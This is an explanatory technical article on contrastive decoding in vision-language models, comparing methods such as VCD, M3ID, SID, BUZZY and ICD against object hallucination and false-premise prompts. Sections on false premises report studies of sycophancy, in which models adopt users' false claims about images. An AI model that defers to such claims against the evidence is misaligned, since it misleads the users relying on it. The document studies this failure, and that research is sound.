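# Contrastive decoding against false claims in prompts to vision-language models

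## How vision-language models choose words and why false claims mislead them

Contrastive decoding is a method for choosing the words that a language model writes. It runs the model twice for each word, once on the real input and once on a deliberately corrupted copy, and subtracts the second set of word scores from the first. This lowers the scores of words that the model would favour whatever the input. Researchers have applied the method to vision-language models, which answer in text about images and text, mostly to stop them from naming objects that are not in the picture. A related error occurs when a user says something false about the picture and the model answers as if it were true. Because of how these models choose words, a method that reduces the first error may not reduce the second.

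### From image and prompt to a word

*Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design. A vision encoder, a network already trained on images, turns the image into a series of vectors. A smaller connecting network converts those vectors into the format in which the language model receives words. The language model then processes a single sequence containing the image vectors, the user's prompt and whatever part of the answer already exists. Everything in that sequence can influence the next word. The model has no separate channel for evidence, so it receives a photograph and a user's remark about the photograph as parts of the same input.

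From the sequence the model computes a logit, a raw score, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p(y) = exp(z_y / T) / Σ_w exp(z_w / T)

Here z_y is the logit of token y, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the prompt is "Is there a dog in the image?" and only the tokens "Yes" and "No" matter, with logits of 2 and 1. Softmax then gives "Yes" a probability of 73% and "No" 27%. Logits of 12 and 11 would give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

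Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "Yes". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same model on the same image answers "No" in about 27 runs out of 100. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens the split to 88% "Yes" and 12% "No", and a temperature of 2 flattens it to 62% and 38%. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), also describes two common ways to limit which tokens can be drawn. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to p. With each of these methods, the model adds the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the computation until it produces a token that marks the end.

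### The language prior

A vision-language model trains first on text and then on a much smaller set of images paired with text. As a result, it has strong expectations about which words go together before it processes an image. These expectations, which come from text alone and don't depend on what the image shows, are called the language prior.

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) shows the effect of the prior in older captioning models. One model wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a picture without a fork. The researchers trained two other models, one that predicted objects from the image alone and one that predicted each word from the preceding words alone. The image model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. The text model's top prediction for the last word was "fork". Among the systems compared, those that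 more often mentioned objects missing from the image also tended to make text-driven errors like this one.

Newer models still tend to invent objects that were common in their training data. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, counted which objects four such models invented. Roughly half of the invented objects were among the ten most frequent types in a standard photo collection that had supplied much of the training material. In pictures with a dining table, more than half were among the ten things that most often appear with dining tables. Models also have a general tendency to answer "Yes", which Bai and colleagues attribute to training conversations that nearly always affirm what is in the picture and seldom contain a refusal or a "No".

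None of this makes the prior a defect to remove outright. The same expectations keep the model's sentences grammatical.

### Neutral questions and false premises

Suppose a photograph contains a newspaper but no magazine. If a user asks whether there is a magazine in the image and the model answers "Yes", the error is called object hallucination, because the model affirms an absent object that the question did not claim was there. If a user instead asks whether the magazine is to the left or right of the newspaper, the question presupposes that there is a magazine. A model that answers "left" has accepted a false premise, which is a claim stated or presupposed in the prompt that the image contradicts.

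The example comes from *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models with both kinds of question about the same absent objects. For each of 258 photographs, the researchers picked an object that was present and a lookalike that was not. When asked the neutral question, the models correctly said the lookalike was absent 77.78% of the time. When the question assumed the lookalike was present, they rejected the premise only 43.51% of the time. (Both averages count five of the models twice, with and without a reasoning mode.) Accuracy was 72.76% when the same templates presupposed an absent object picked at random, so wording alone does not explain the drop. The false premise was more misleading when the photograph contained a similar object. Reasoning before answering lowered the average accuracy of the five models tested in both modes from 60.93% to 40.16%.

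A false premise can be an opinion added to the question. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy in Vision-Language Models*, give the example "Is there a dog in the image? It seems like there isn't" for a picture that contains a dog. The false claim is in its own sentence, and the model can contradict it by just answering "Yes".

A false claim is harder to correct when a question presupposes it. In another of the paper's examples, the question "Why are there five ducks in the image?" accompanies a picture of six ducks. Any direct answer to the "why" accepts the wrong number, so the model has to start a different kind of sentence to correct it. Presuppositions can mislead people too. The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus showed in 1975 that people are more likely to report having seen an object if an earlier question presupposed it.

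The false claim can also appear in a background passage before the question. A paragraph about a street scene might mention a parked bicycle that the photograph does not show, and the user might then ask whether there is a bicycle in the image. The prompt then contains a false claim even though the question is neutral.

### Why models give way, and how often

A false claim can mislead the model partly because it is text in the sequence, so it affects every logit that follows. The words "It seems like there isn't" can make "No" a more likely continuation, much as "broccoli and a" makes "fork" more likely. Training can add to this effect. Rahman, Anwar and colleagues (2025), in *PENDULUM*, point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people rate highly, and people tend to like agreement.

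In *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025) found that a user's opinion also sways models more when the facts come from a picture than when the same facts come from a written description. The open model InternVL2-Llama3-76B changed 13.06% of its answers when it had the picture and 0.14% when it had the description. GPT-4o changed 12.36% and 7.5%. Models changed more answers when the image resolution was lower. Pi and colleagues conclude that models are less confident about images because they have had less training on them. That is plausible, but a blurred picture also gives a model better reason to trust the user, so the resolution result does not necessarily show a fault.

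Users are often right, so their hints can help a model as well as mislead it. Rahman and colleagues tested both effects by asking about 2,000 questions without a hint, with a true hint and with a false one. On puzzle pictures, Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max scored 43% without a hint, 100% with a true one and 3% with a false one. In effect, it gave whatever answer the user suggested. Over all pictures, the false hint turned a right answer into a wrong one on 8% of questions for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 17% for Qwen-VL-Max and 23% for the small open model Janus-Pro-7B. Janus-Pro got only 48% right without a hint, so it lost nearly half of its correct answers. GPT-5 had the lowest rate, 5%, but its published accuracies with and without the false hint are identical in every picture category, which looks like a copying error and makes its result harder to trust.

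A different measure, how often a model corrects the user, nearly reverses that ranking. In *FPCO-Dialog*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) held ten-turn conversations with 20 models and, from the fourth turn on, kept misdescribing the same object, for instance by calling a train a bus. Qwen-VL-Max corrected the user in 68.8% of the turns with a false description, GPT-5.4 in 29.4% and GPT-5 in 7.9%. On average, the models corrected 56% of wrong identities, 41% of wrong attributes such as colour, and 15% of wrong locations.

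The two studies count different things. When the user asked about "the bus on the tracks", GPT-5.4 replied, "Yes, it appears to be at a station platform." This answers the question without correcting the error, and Ma and colleagues do not call it a mistake. The model may have left the error uncorrected out of courtesy, or it may have missed the mismatch, and their measure does not distinguish between the two. A rate of "giving way" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes replies that leave the error uncorrected.

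### The standard object tests

Most claims about contrastive decoding in vision-language models rest on older tests with neutral prompts.

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which checks captions for objects that are not in the image. One version gives the share of mentioned objects that are invented, and the other gives the share of sentences with at least one invented object. If a picture has no bench, the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" scores one third on the first version, because one of its three objects is invented, and 1 on the second. Scores depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Li and colleagues found invented objects in 32.7% of the captions by LLaVA, an open model used throughout this research, when they requested a "short caption", and in 62.7% when they requested a "brief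 description".

They proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) as a steadier alternative. It uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", with equal numbers of present and absent objects. The absent objects come in three sets: random objects, popular objects that are frequent across the whole collection, and adversarial objects that usually appear with those in the picture. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) describes the adversarial set as the hardest, because it exploits the language prior. The even balance exposes a model that simply agrees, since always answering "Yes" would get only 50% right. On the random set, LLaVA answered "Yes" 95% of the time and got 54% right.

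MME (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is broader than POPE. Its 14 subtasks use yes/no questions to test both perception, such as the existence, number, colour and position of objects, and cognition, such as commonsense reasoning. Researchers still report results on both benchmarks, as in *Test-Time Latent Computation to Improve Visual Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026).

None of the three, in its standard form, includes a false claim in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues had to add misleading sentences to POPE to test whether such claims mislead a model, and they suspect that methods for reducing ordinary hallucination may not work against them. A better score on standard POPE is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a model has become harder to mislead.

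### Contrastive decoding in text models

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, devised the method for models without images, and for another problem. Greedy decoding tends to produce repetitive text, while sampling drifts off topic as unlucky draws pile up. Small models have these faults to a greater degree than large ones. So the researchers ran a large "expert" model of 13 billion parameters beside a small "amateur" of 125 million, and scored each candidate token by the difference

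log p_expert(y) − log p_amateur(y)

In their example, the expert gives high probability to "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which repeat earlier words, and only 10% to the correct continuation, "1961". The amateur also gives the repetitions high probability, so the subtraction lowers their scores and leaves "1961" with the highest score.

Subtraction alone can favor the wrong token in two ways. The expert gave the nonsense token "NetMessage" a probability of about 3 in a billion, but the amateur gave it one tens of thousands of times lower, so it scored higher than any sensible word. Subtraction can also penalize an easy token. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability close to 1, so the difference is close to zero and worse continuations score higher. Li and colleagues therefore added a plausibility filter, which discards every token whose probability under the expert is below a set fraction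 (they used one tenth) of the top token's. This removes "NetMessage" and leaves "orn" without competitors. With the filter, human judges comparing texts for coherence preferred contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as top-p sampling.

In *Beyond Tokens*, Wang and colleagues write the general form in terms of logits:

p = softmax(z⁺ + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

For vision-language models, the scores z⁺ come from the main pass, which runs the model on the real image and the user's actual prompt. The scores z⁻ come from the contrast pass, and the method subtracts them. The contrast strength α sets how heavily the contrast pass counts, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding.

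Li and colleagues note that one model can serve as both expert and amateur if the amateur receives less of the context. The vision-language versions build on a similar idea. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) gives the contrast pass a noised or missing image, and instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) gives it a disturbed instruction. Both methods were designed to reduce object hallucination, where the error comes from the model's own expectations, whereas a false premise comes from the user's prompt. The open questions are whether subtracting a contrast pass weakens the influence of such a premise, and how much the subtraction reduces fluency and adds to decoding time.

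## Subtracting the scores from a noised or missing image

In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added increasing amounts of noise to a photograph of a black banana among colourful fruit. As the noise grew, "black" became a less probable answer for the banana's colour, and the models favoured "yellow" and "green", the usual colours of bananas in text. On noisy pictures the models also invented more objects that are common in COCO, the photo collection behind POPE, or that often appear near a dining table. The answers to a noised picture therefore show roughly what a model would write from the language prior and patterns in its training data. VCD grew out of these observations and subtracts the scores for the noised picture from those for the original.

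### How VCD chooses a word

The noise follows a recipe from diffusion models, a family of image generators. Each step shrinks the pixel values slightly and adds a little random noise:

v_t = √(1 − γ) · v_{t−1} + √γ · ε

Here v_0 is the original image, ε is fresh Gaussian noise, and γ sets how much noise each step adds. Leng and colleagues give γ as 0.1 and use 999 steps for POPE and 500 for MME. If γ stayed constant, the original image would fall to about half a percent of its strength after 100 steps, so those settings would erase it. But *BUZZY* (Roh, Park and colleagues, 2026), which reran VCD with the default settings of its released code, describes a schedule in which the amount of noise changes from step to step, and how much of the image survives depends on that schedule.

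With the noised copy ready, VCD produces each token as follows:

1. The main pass runs the model on the real image, the user's prompt and the answer so far.
2. The contrast pass runs the same model on the noised image, with the same prompt and the same partial answer.
3. For every token, the method computes (1 + α) · logit(real image) − α · logit(noised image).
4. The plausibility filter discards tokens whose probability in the main pass is too low.
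5. Softmax turns the remaining scores into probabilities, and sampling or greedy decoding picks a token. The token joins the partial answer in both passes.

The expression in step 3 is the general formula for contrastive decoding with its terms rearranged: the real-image logit plus α times the difference between the two logits. The default contrast strength is α = 1.

Some invented logits show how this can rescue the black banana:

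| Token | Real image | Noised image | Combined score (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| black | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| yellow | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Between these two tokens, ordinary decoding gives "yellow" 57% and "black" 43%. The combined score is 2 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 3.5 for "black" and 2 × 2.3 − 2.5 = 2.1 for "yellow", which gives "black" 80%. "Black" gains because its score depends on the picture. Adding noise to the image lowered its logit by 1.5 and raised that of "yellow" by 0.2, and the subtraction shifts each logit by α times that change in the opposite direction. A contrast strength of α = 0.2 would be enough to put "black" ahead.

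The method works only if the noise lowers the right answer's logit more than the wrong answer's. If the noise had lowered both by the same amount, the gap between them would have stayed the same and "yellow" would still have scored higher.

### The plausibility filter

Subtraction can also promote a token that makes no sense, as it did with "NetMessage" in the text models. Suppose the token "carpet" has a logit of −0.5 on the real image and −5.0 on the noised one. Its combined score is 4.0, which beats "black", although neither pass considers it a likely answer. Leng and colleagues therefore took over the filter from the text version. It keeps a token y only if

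p(y | real image) ≥ β · max_w p(w | real image)

and gives every other token a probability of zero. With the default β = 0.1, a token must be at least a tenth as probable as the top one, which means that its logit can be at most 2.3 lower. "Black" is 74% as probable as "yellow" in the main pass, so it stays. "Carpet" is 6% as probable, so the filter removes it.

The filter also protects easy tokens from the subtraction, as it did with "orn" in the text models. Leng and colleagues point out that a noised image leaves the model's grammar and common sense intact, so the contrast pass gives high scores to many good tokens. If the top token has more than about 91% probability, no other token can reach a tenth of that, so only the top token is left. VCD can therefore overturn a yes-or-no answer only if the model gave it less than about 91% probability.

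On the four MME subtasks that test for hallucination (existence, count, position and colour), the strictness of VCD's filter (β) affected LLaVA-1.5's total score more than the strength of the subtraction (α). Stricter filtering raised the total from 577 with no filter to 592 with β = 0.1 and 635 with β = 0.5. Changing α from 0.25 to 1 only moved the total between 578 and 592.

### The original results

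Leng and colleagues tested VCD on three open models from 2023, LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL, each built on a language model with about 7 billion parameters. Their version of POPE had 27,000 questions about pictures from three collections. Compared with plain sampling, VCD raised both accuracy and F1 in every combination of model, collection and question set. F1 combines precision (the share of "Yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that get a "Yes"). The largest F1 gain was 7.4 points, from 74.84 to 82.23, for Qwen-VL on the popular set of the GQA collection.

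On the adversarial COCO questions, VCD made LLaVA-1.5 more accurate overall but also more prone to affirming absent objects, the error that the method was meant to prevent. The model affirmed 83% of the present objects with VCD, up from 73%, but the published precision and recall imply that it also affirmed about 22% of the absent ones, up from 15%. InstructBLIP's precision on the same questions rose from 74% to 80% with VCD while its recall stayed at 79%, so it affirmed fewer absent objects.

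The size of the gain also depended on the baseline. For LLaVA-1.5 on the random COCO set, VCD added 4.4 points of accuracy to plain sampling. It added 7.7 points to top-k sampling at a temperature of 1.5, which raises the chance of picking a less likely token, and 1.4 points to greedy decoding (from 87.1% to 88.5%). Later researchers have questioned how much of these gains comes from the subtraction.

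Results on other tasks were mostly positive. The total on the four MME subtasks rose by 7% for LLaVA-1.5, 2% for Qwen-VL and 18% for InstructBLIP, although Qwen-VL and InstructBLIP lost a few points on questions about position. For free-form answers, Leng and colleagues used GPT-4V to grade replies about 24 varied images on a ten-point scale. Qwen-VL's accuracy grade rose from 4.76 to 6.69 and LLaVA-1.5's from 3.23 to 4.15. This is weaker evidence than the POPE results because there were so few images and the grader was another vision-language model.

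### Removing the image

Leaving the picture out measures the language prior more directly than adding noise to the picture. *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (Favero, Zancato and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that does this, M3ID (Multi-Modal Mutual-Information Decoding). Its contrast pass receives the prompt and the answer so far, but no image.

Favero and colleagues had compared LLaVA's word probabilities with and without the image while it wrote captions. The longer the caption became, the closer the two sets of probabilities were, and the more objects the model invented. Some of this convergence is harmless, because a caption that already mentions a kitchen makes many of the following words predictable from text alone. But it suggests that the image loses influence as an answer grows, so M3ID makes the correction grow too:

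log p(y | image) + (e^{λt} − 1) · [log p(y | image) − log p(y | no image)]

Here t is the position in the answer and λ sets how fast the correction grows. The formula is the same as VCD's except that the contrast strength grows with t, since log-probabilities and logits give the same result after softmax. With λ = 0.02, the value that worked best for captions, the strength is 0.2 at the tenth token, passes VCD's default of 1 at about the 35th, and reaches 6.4 at the 100th.

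M3ID uses a confidence threshold instead of VCD's filter. When the main pass gives its top token a probability above the threshold (0.3 in the best setting), M3ID skips the subtraction for that token. This protects tokens that text alone predicts correctly, such as "butter" after "peanut".

M3ID lowered the share of mentioned objects that were invented from 8.1% to 5.9% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA and from 7.4% to 5.5% for the 13-billion-parameter version. Shorter or vaguer captions could have produced the same drop, so Favero and colleagues also measured what share of the objects in the picture the captions mentioned. It rose from 53.3% to 55.1% for the smaller model and fell from 55.2% to 54.0% for the larger. The older formula from text models, with the image-free pass as the amateur, reduced invented objects to 6.3% and 6.5%, so the growing correction explains only part of the improvement.

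Too much correction makes captions worse. With λ = 0.1, the smaller model's captions covered only 45.5% of the real objects, and the share of invented objects went back up to 7.2%. The subtraction penalizes whatever the prior predicts, including things that are really in the image. Favero and colleagues give the example of a picture of a dog on a leash with a man beside it. A strongly corrected caption may leave out the man, because the words "dog on a leash" already make a person likely.

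On POPE, M3ID raised the accuracy of the larger model, an early LLaVA, from 63.8% to 77.5%. Without M3ID, the model answered "Yes" to 83.7% of the questions, although half of them were about absent objects. With M3ID, it answered "Yes" to 61.8%. VCD had the opposite effect on LLaVA-1.5, making it answer "Yes" more often.

### Comparing kinds of image change

Whether the subtraction moves answers towards "Yes" or "No" depends on how the model answers in the contrast pass. Lee, Tsai and Chiu (2024), in *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models*, examined those answers for the same three models that Leng and colleagues had used. Given a changed image, InstructBLIP tended to answer "Yes" and LLaVA-1.5 tended to answer "No". Subtracting scores that lean towards one answer raises the other. This fits the original VCD results, in which LLaVA-1.5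 said "Yes" to more objects, both present and absent, and InstructBLIP said "Yes" to fewer absent ones. A POPE score can therefore improve because the subtraction offsets a model's general leaning towards one answer, even if the model interprets the image no more accurately.

Lee and colleagues compared four contrast passes. Two used VCD's noised image and M3ID's missing image. A third used a copy of the image shrunk to 1/32 of its width and height and then enlarged, which removes the detail. For the fourth, an image-editing model inserted the object in question. If the question is "Is there a car in the image?", the editing instruction is "a car". When the photograph has no car, the edit ideally adds one, so the contrast pass strongly favours "Yes" and the subtraction pushes the answer towards "No". If a car is already there, the edit changes little, the two passes give similar scores, and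 the answer stays the same.

Averaged over POPE and MME, accuracy was 78.5% without contrast. It rose to 81.0% with noise, 81.4% with editing, 82.1% with no image and 82.4% with the shrunken image. These are probably gains over sampling rather than greedy decoding, because LLaVA-1.5 started at 83.2% on random POPE questions, which is almost the same as the sampling figure from Leng and colleagues and well below their greedy one. The gains also differed greatly between models. Editing raised InstructBLIP's accuracy on the adversarial set from 75.2% to 82.9%, but left LLaVA-1.5's on the random set unchanged at 83.2%.

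Lee and colleagues found that every kind of contrast corrected some wrong answers and made some correct ones wrong. Accuracy rose because the corrections outnumbered the new errors, but the net gain doesn't show how many answers changed. For InstructBLIP, adding noise to the image or shrinking it made more correct answers wrong than the other two methods did. Lee and colleagues attribute this to how little those changes alter the model's predictions. If the model still favours the correct answer when given the altered image, the method subtracts a high score from that answer. On the adversarial set, editing the image caused the fewest new errors for InstructBLIP and the most for Qwen-VL, so no kind of image was safest in every case.

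For InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, the different contrast passes also corrected largely different questions. Suo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Octopus* when they ran VCD, M3ID and AVISC on LLaVA-1.5. AVISC's contrast pass keeps image information that is irrelevant to the question. In about 60% of cases only some of the methods helped, and in about 10% all three did. (Suo and colleagues describe M3ID as hiding the question instead of the image, so it is unclear which version they tested.) They conclude that hallucinations have several causes and that each method treats one of them. Another possible explanation is that each method mainly changes answers that were nearly tied, which would also lead the methods to correct different questions.

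Both teams tried combining methods. Lee and colleagues subtracted all four contrast passes at once, giving more weight to those with more uncertain predictions, and reached 83.3%, about one point above the best single method. Suo and colleagues trained a small network to choose one of the three methods, or none, for each token. This raised accuracy on the COCO part of POPE from 82.0% to 85.8%, compared with 83.4% for the best single method. But they trained the network on 7,000 similar questions about COCO pictures, so some of the gain may come from that training and not from the choice of method.

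### Keeping the parts of the image that the model ignores

Noise covers the whole image, regardless of the question. Huo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Introspective Decoding*, argue that this often produces untargeted errors, and that subtracting them mostly adds noise to the scores. A useful contrast pass should make the particular mistake the model is at risk of making. Their method, SID, tries to induce that mistake using the model's own attention weights, which set how much each part of the input contributes to the next word.

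The contrast pass in SID uses the real image. The model's first three layers (five in InstructBLIP) process all the image tokens, the vectors that represent parts of the picture. SID then ranks these tokens by the attention they get from the latest word and keeps only the lowest 10% for the remaining layers. If the question is about a cup in the foreground, the tokens it keeps mostly show the background. The contrast pass therefore has general information about the scene from the early layers but lacks the evidence about the cup, so it relies on what usually appears in such a scene. SID repeats the selection for every new word, then subtracts and filters as VCD does.

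Results depend on the layer at which the image tokens are removed. Huo and colleagues found that removing all of them after the first layer worked less well, because the contrast pass's output then no longer reflected the scene. Removing them in a late layer had little effect, because the model had already processed the image and the two passes gave almost the same scores.

With greedy decoding, SID raised LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy on adversarial POPE questions across three photo collections from 79.1% to 83.2%, while VCD lowered it to 78.1%. The share of detailed captions with at least one invented object fell from 49.6% to 44.2% with SID and to 46.8% with VCD. SID also depended less on the plausibility filter. On the adversarial COCO questions with sampling, removing the filter lowered VCD's accuracy from 80.9% to 76.2%, below the 78.7% of plain sampling. SID's accuracy fell only from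 82.6% to 82.2%.

Huo and colleagues also tested a simpler method that adds weight to the parts of the picture that attention identifies as important, without subtracting anything. They kept the most attended tokens in the second pass and added its scores. This did almost as well as SID on random questions (89.1% against 89.3%) but worse on adversarial ones (80.1% against 83.3%), so subtraction helped somewhat on the questions where the prior is most misleading. The figures for SID come from its developers, who took some of the competing results from earlier papers and reran the other methods themselves.

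### Subtracting text-only scores in multiple-choice questions

BUZZY applies the image-free contrast to multiple-choice questions. The answer options are part of the prompt, and the model can favour a plausible wrong option whatever the picture shows. In one example from Roh and colleagues, the picture shows people practising taekwondo, and one option describes a man fishing on a riverbank. Without the image, the model gives nearly all the probability to the fishing option. With the image, it still picks that option under greedy decoding, but subtracting the image-free scores makes it choose the taekwondo option.

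The method runs the model once with the image and once without it, keeping the question and options the same, and scores only the option letters:

score(c) = logit(c | image and text) − 0.5 · logit(c | text alone)

Doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged and gives 2 · logit(with image) − logit(without image). VCD uses the same weights when α = 1, so BUZZY differs from VCD mainly in its contrast pass, which takes less compute because it contains no image tokens.

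Roh and colleagues tested five open models on five benchmarks, three of them about scientific images (figures from papers and journal covers). The table gives each model's average accuracy in percent:

| Model | Greedy decoding | VCD | ICD | BUZZY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 53.45 | 53.81 | 47.69 | 56.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 60.09 | 61.22 | 58.69 | 63.05 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 52.75 | 55.36 | 51.86 | 57.09 |
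| Molmo-7B-D | 44.10 | 46.45 | 41.66 | 46.93 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 61.87 | 62.40 | 57.92 | 65.59 |
| Average | 54.45 | 55.85 | 51.56 | 57.84 |

BUZZY had the best average with every model and beat greedy decoding by 3.4 points overall, while VCD beat it by 1.4. Because greedy decoding involves no random sampling, unlucky draws in the baseline cannot explain either gain. BUZZY's advantage over greedy decoding was statistically significant in 21 of the 25 combinations of model and benchmark, but its advantage over VCD was significant in only 10, with no correction for the number of tests. Its 2-point average lead over VCD is therefore decent evidence that an image-free pass suits multiple-choice questions better than a noised image, though not for every model and benchmark. Too strong a contrast again reduced performance, with BUZZY's average falling to 55.57% when the weight was raised from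 0.5 to 0.9.

Roh and colleagues also tested whether the corrected answers depended on the picture. They isolated the part of the with-image scores that does not follow the text-only scores. Among the questions that BUZZY had corrected, this part was higher for the right answer than for the original error 81% of the time. The figure fell to 58% with a similar picture and to 52%, close to chance, with a random one. This part of the scores clearly carries information from the image. But the 81% is high partly because Roh and colleagues had selected questions on which the subtraction succeeded. Among the questions that BUZZY had spoiled, this part was higher for the right answer only 17% of the time with the original picture, so a score that depends on the image can still be wrong.

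The gain was smaller in a version of Qwen3-VL-8B with extra training on charts. Its average rose from 68.64% with greedy decoding to 69.43% with VCD and 70.53% with BUZZY. ICD, which changes the instruction instead of the image, averaged 68.14%. It also averaged below greedy decoding with each of the other five models.

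## Subtracting the scores from a disturbed instruction

ICD was the weakest method in that comparison. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) left the image intact in the contrast pass and put a short role description, such as "You are a confused object detector", before the instruction. They expected this prefix to make the model invent more objects, so that subtracting the scores from that pass would lower the scores of those objects.

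Researchers had already tried altered prompts with text-only models. *Instructive Decoding* describes a method that subtracts the predictions a model makes when given a "noisy" version of its instruction, which helps the model follow kinds of instruction it was not trained on. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that a badly prompted copy of a large model could supply the scores to subtract, although a separate small model worked better. Wang and colleagues took their inspiration from machine translation, where a similar subtraction discourages translations into the wrong language.

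### How ICD chooses a word

Suppose a user gives the model a picture of a dog with the instruction "Describe this photo in detail". Both passes use the real image and the answer so far, but the contrast pass adds the role prefix before the instruction. The method then subtracts the scores, applies the plausibility filter and chooses a token, in the same order as VCD.

In an illustration by Wang and colleagues, the prefix raises the scores of "person" and "fork", neither of which is in the picture. The subtraction lowers both scores, leaving "dog" with the highest. As with VCD, this works only if the disturbance raises the wrong word's logit relative to the right word's.

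### The role of the Q-Former

Wang and colleagues designed ICD around models such as InstructBLIP, in which the instruction affects what the language model receives from the image. InstructBLIP connects its vision encoder to its language model through a Q-Former, a small transformer with a fixed set of learned query vectors that extract information from the encoder's output. The language model receives only this extracted information about the image. The Q-Former also takes the instruction as input, so a question about a dog and a question about the colour of a wall can produce different image vectors from the same photograph.

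A prefix in the Q-Former can therefore degrade the visual information without changing the image. The documentation of the released code, PostMindLab's *ICD*, describes the result as "vague and incomplete visual features". In InstructBLIP, ICD resembles VCD more than its name suggests, because both methods give the language model worse image vectors in the contrast pass.

The code has two versions of this contrast pass. In one, the Q-Former receives the prefix joined to the question, as in the paper's equations. In the other, it receives only the prefix, so it extracts image features without using the question.

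LLaVA has no Q-Former. It converts the encoder's output with a simple projection that doesn't take the instruction as input, so the image vectors are identical in both passes. The prefix can act only as extra text in the language model's input, though it may still change how the language model uses the image.

Wang and colleagues tested where to put the prefix, using the random POPE questions about GQA pictures. InstructBLIP's accuracy improved with the prefix in the Q-Former, in the language model's prompt or in both, and most with the Q-Former alone. LLaVA-1.5 also improved with the prefix in the language model's prompt, but by less. They concluded that the Q-Former is the best place for the prefix, a broad conclusion from one question set and two models.

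Later evidence doesn't show that a Q-Former makes ICD reliable. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ICD on five-option questions about which object is in a picture. ICD raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, which has no Q-Former, from 71.1% to 77.5%, but lowered that of InstructBLIP, which has one, from 47.2% to 41.7%.

The original experiments also included miniGPT4, which has an older kind of Q-Former. Wang and colleagues credit InstructBLIP with adding the instruction to the Q-Former's input. If miniGPT4's Q-Former received no instruction, the prefix could have worked only through its language model, and the explanation based on image features would not account for miniGPT4's gains.

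### Encouraging and confusing prefixes

Wang and colleagues tried two kinds of prefix. Negative prefixes were meant to make the model less certain how the image and the text fit together. One casts the model as a confused detector that gives "a fuzzy overview or impression of the image". Positive prefixes were meant to have the opposite effect. One was "You are an object detector to recognize every different object", and another added advice to focus on shapes, colours and relationships.

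They ran the model on COCO pictures with no prefix, a positive prefix and a negative prefix, and measured how often it invented objects that are common in COCO and objects that often appear with dining tables. Both prefixes increased these errors, the negative one more than the positive one.

That second result casts some doubt on the idea that the model becomes confused because it follows the prefix's instruction to be. Perhaps any unfamiliar text before the instruction disrupts the Q-Former, regardless of meaning. The positive prefix might also have caused errors for a different reason, since a request to recognize every object could lead the model to name more of them. Testing a meaningless prefix of the same length would have helped distinguish these explanations.

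### The user's claim remains in both passes

The prefix describes a role for the model and makes no claim about the picture. ICD uses the same prefix for every image and every question. Lee and colleagues describe ICD as using "deceptive prompts", which could wrongly suggest that the method subtracts the effect of misleading statements about the image.

Suppose a user asks about a picture with a dog in it: "Is there a dog in the image? It seems like there isn't." The main pass receives both sentences, and the contrast pass receives them with "You are a confused object detector" in front. The false claim can therefore push both sets of logits towards "No", and ICD has no step that identifies or removes the claim. In the version of the code that gives the Q-Former only the prefix, the claim doesn't affect image feature extraction in the contrast pass, but the language model still receives it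 in the question.

Subtracting the scores in ICD doesn't isolate the effect of the claim, because the two passes differ in whether they contain the prefix, not in whether they contain the claim. The subtraction might still weaken the claim's influence if the prefix made the model more susceptible to it, but Wang and colleagues did not test this. The word "instruction" in the method's name refers to the text that the method disturbs, not to protection against misleading instructions.

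### Two ways to weight the main pass

The published formula for ICD differs from the one for VCD. With the filter left out, it is

softmax(logit(y | image, instruction) − λ · logit(y | image, prefix + instruction))

where λ is the contrast strength, set to 1. Later work, including that of Chen and colleagues, puts ICD in the same form as VCD:

softmax((1 + α) · logit(y | image, instruction) − α · logit(y | image, prefix + instruction))

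With λ = 1 and α = 1, both formulas subtract the contrast pass once. But the first counts the main pass once and the second counts it twice, which can change the answer. Some invented logits show how:

| Token | Main pass | Contrast pass | Published formula (λ = 1) | Later form (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| No | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

The main pass alone gives "Yes" a probability of 73%. Adding the prefix lowers the logit of "Yes" by 0.1 and that of "No" by 0.4. The published formula scores each answer only by the size of its drop, which gives "No" a probability of 57%. The later form adds the size of each drop to the answer's logit from the main pass, which gives "Yes" a probability of 67%.

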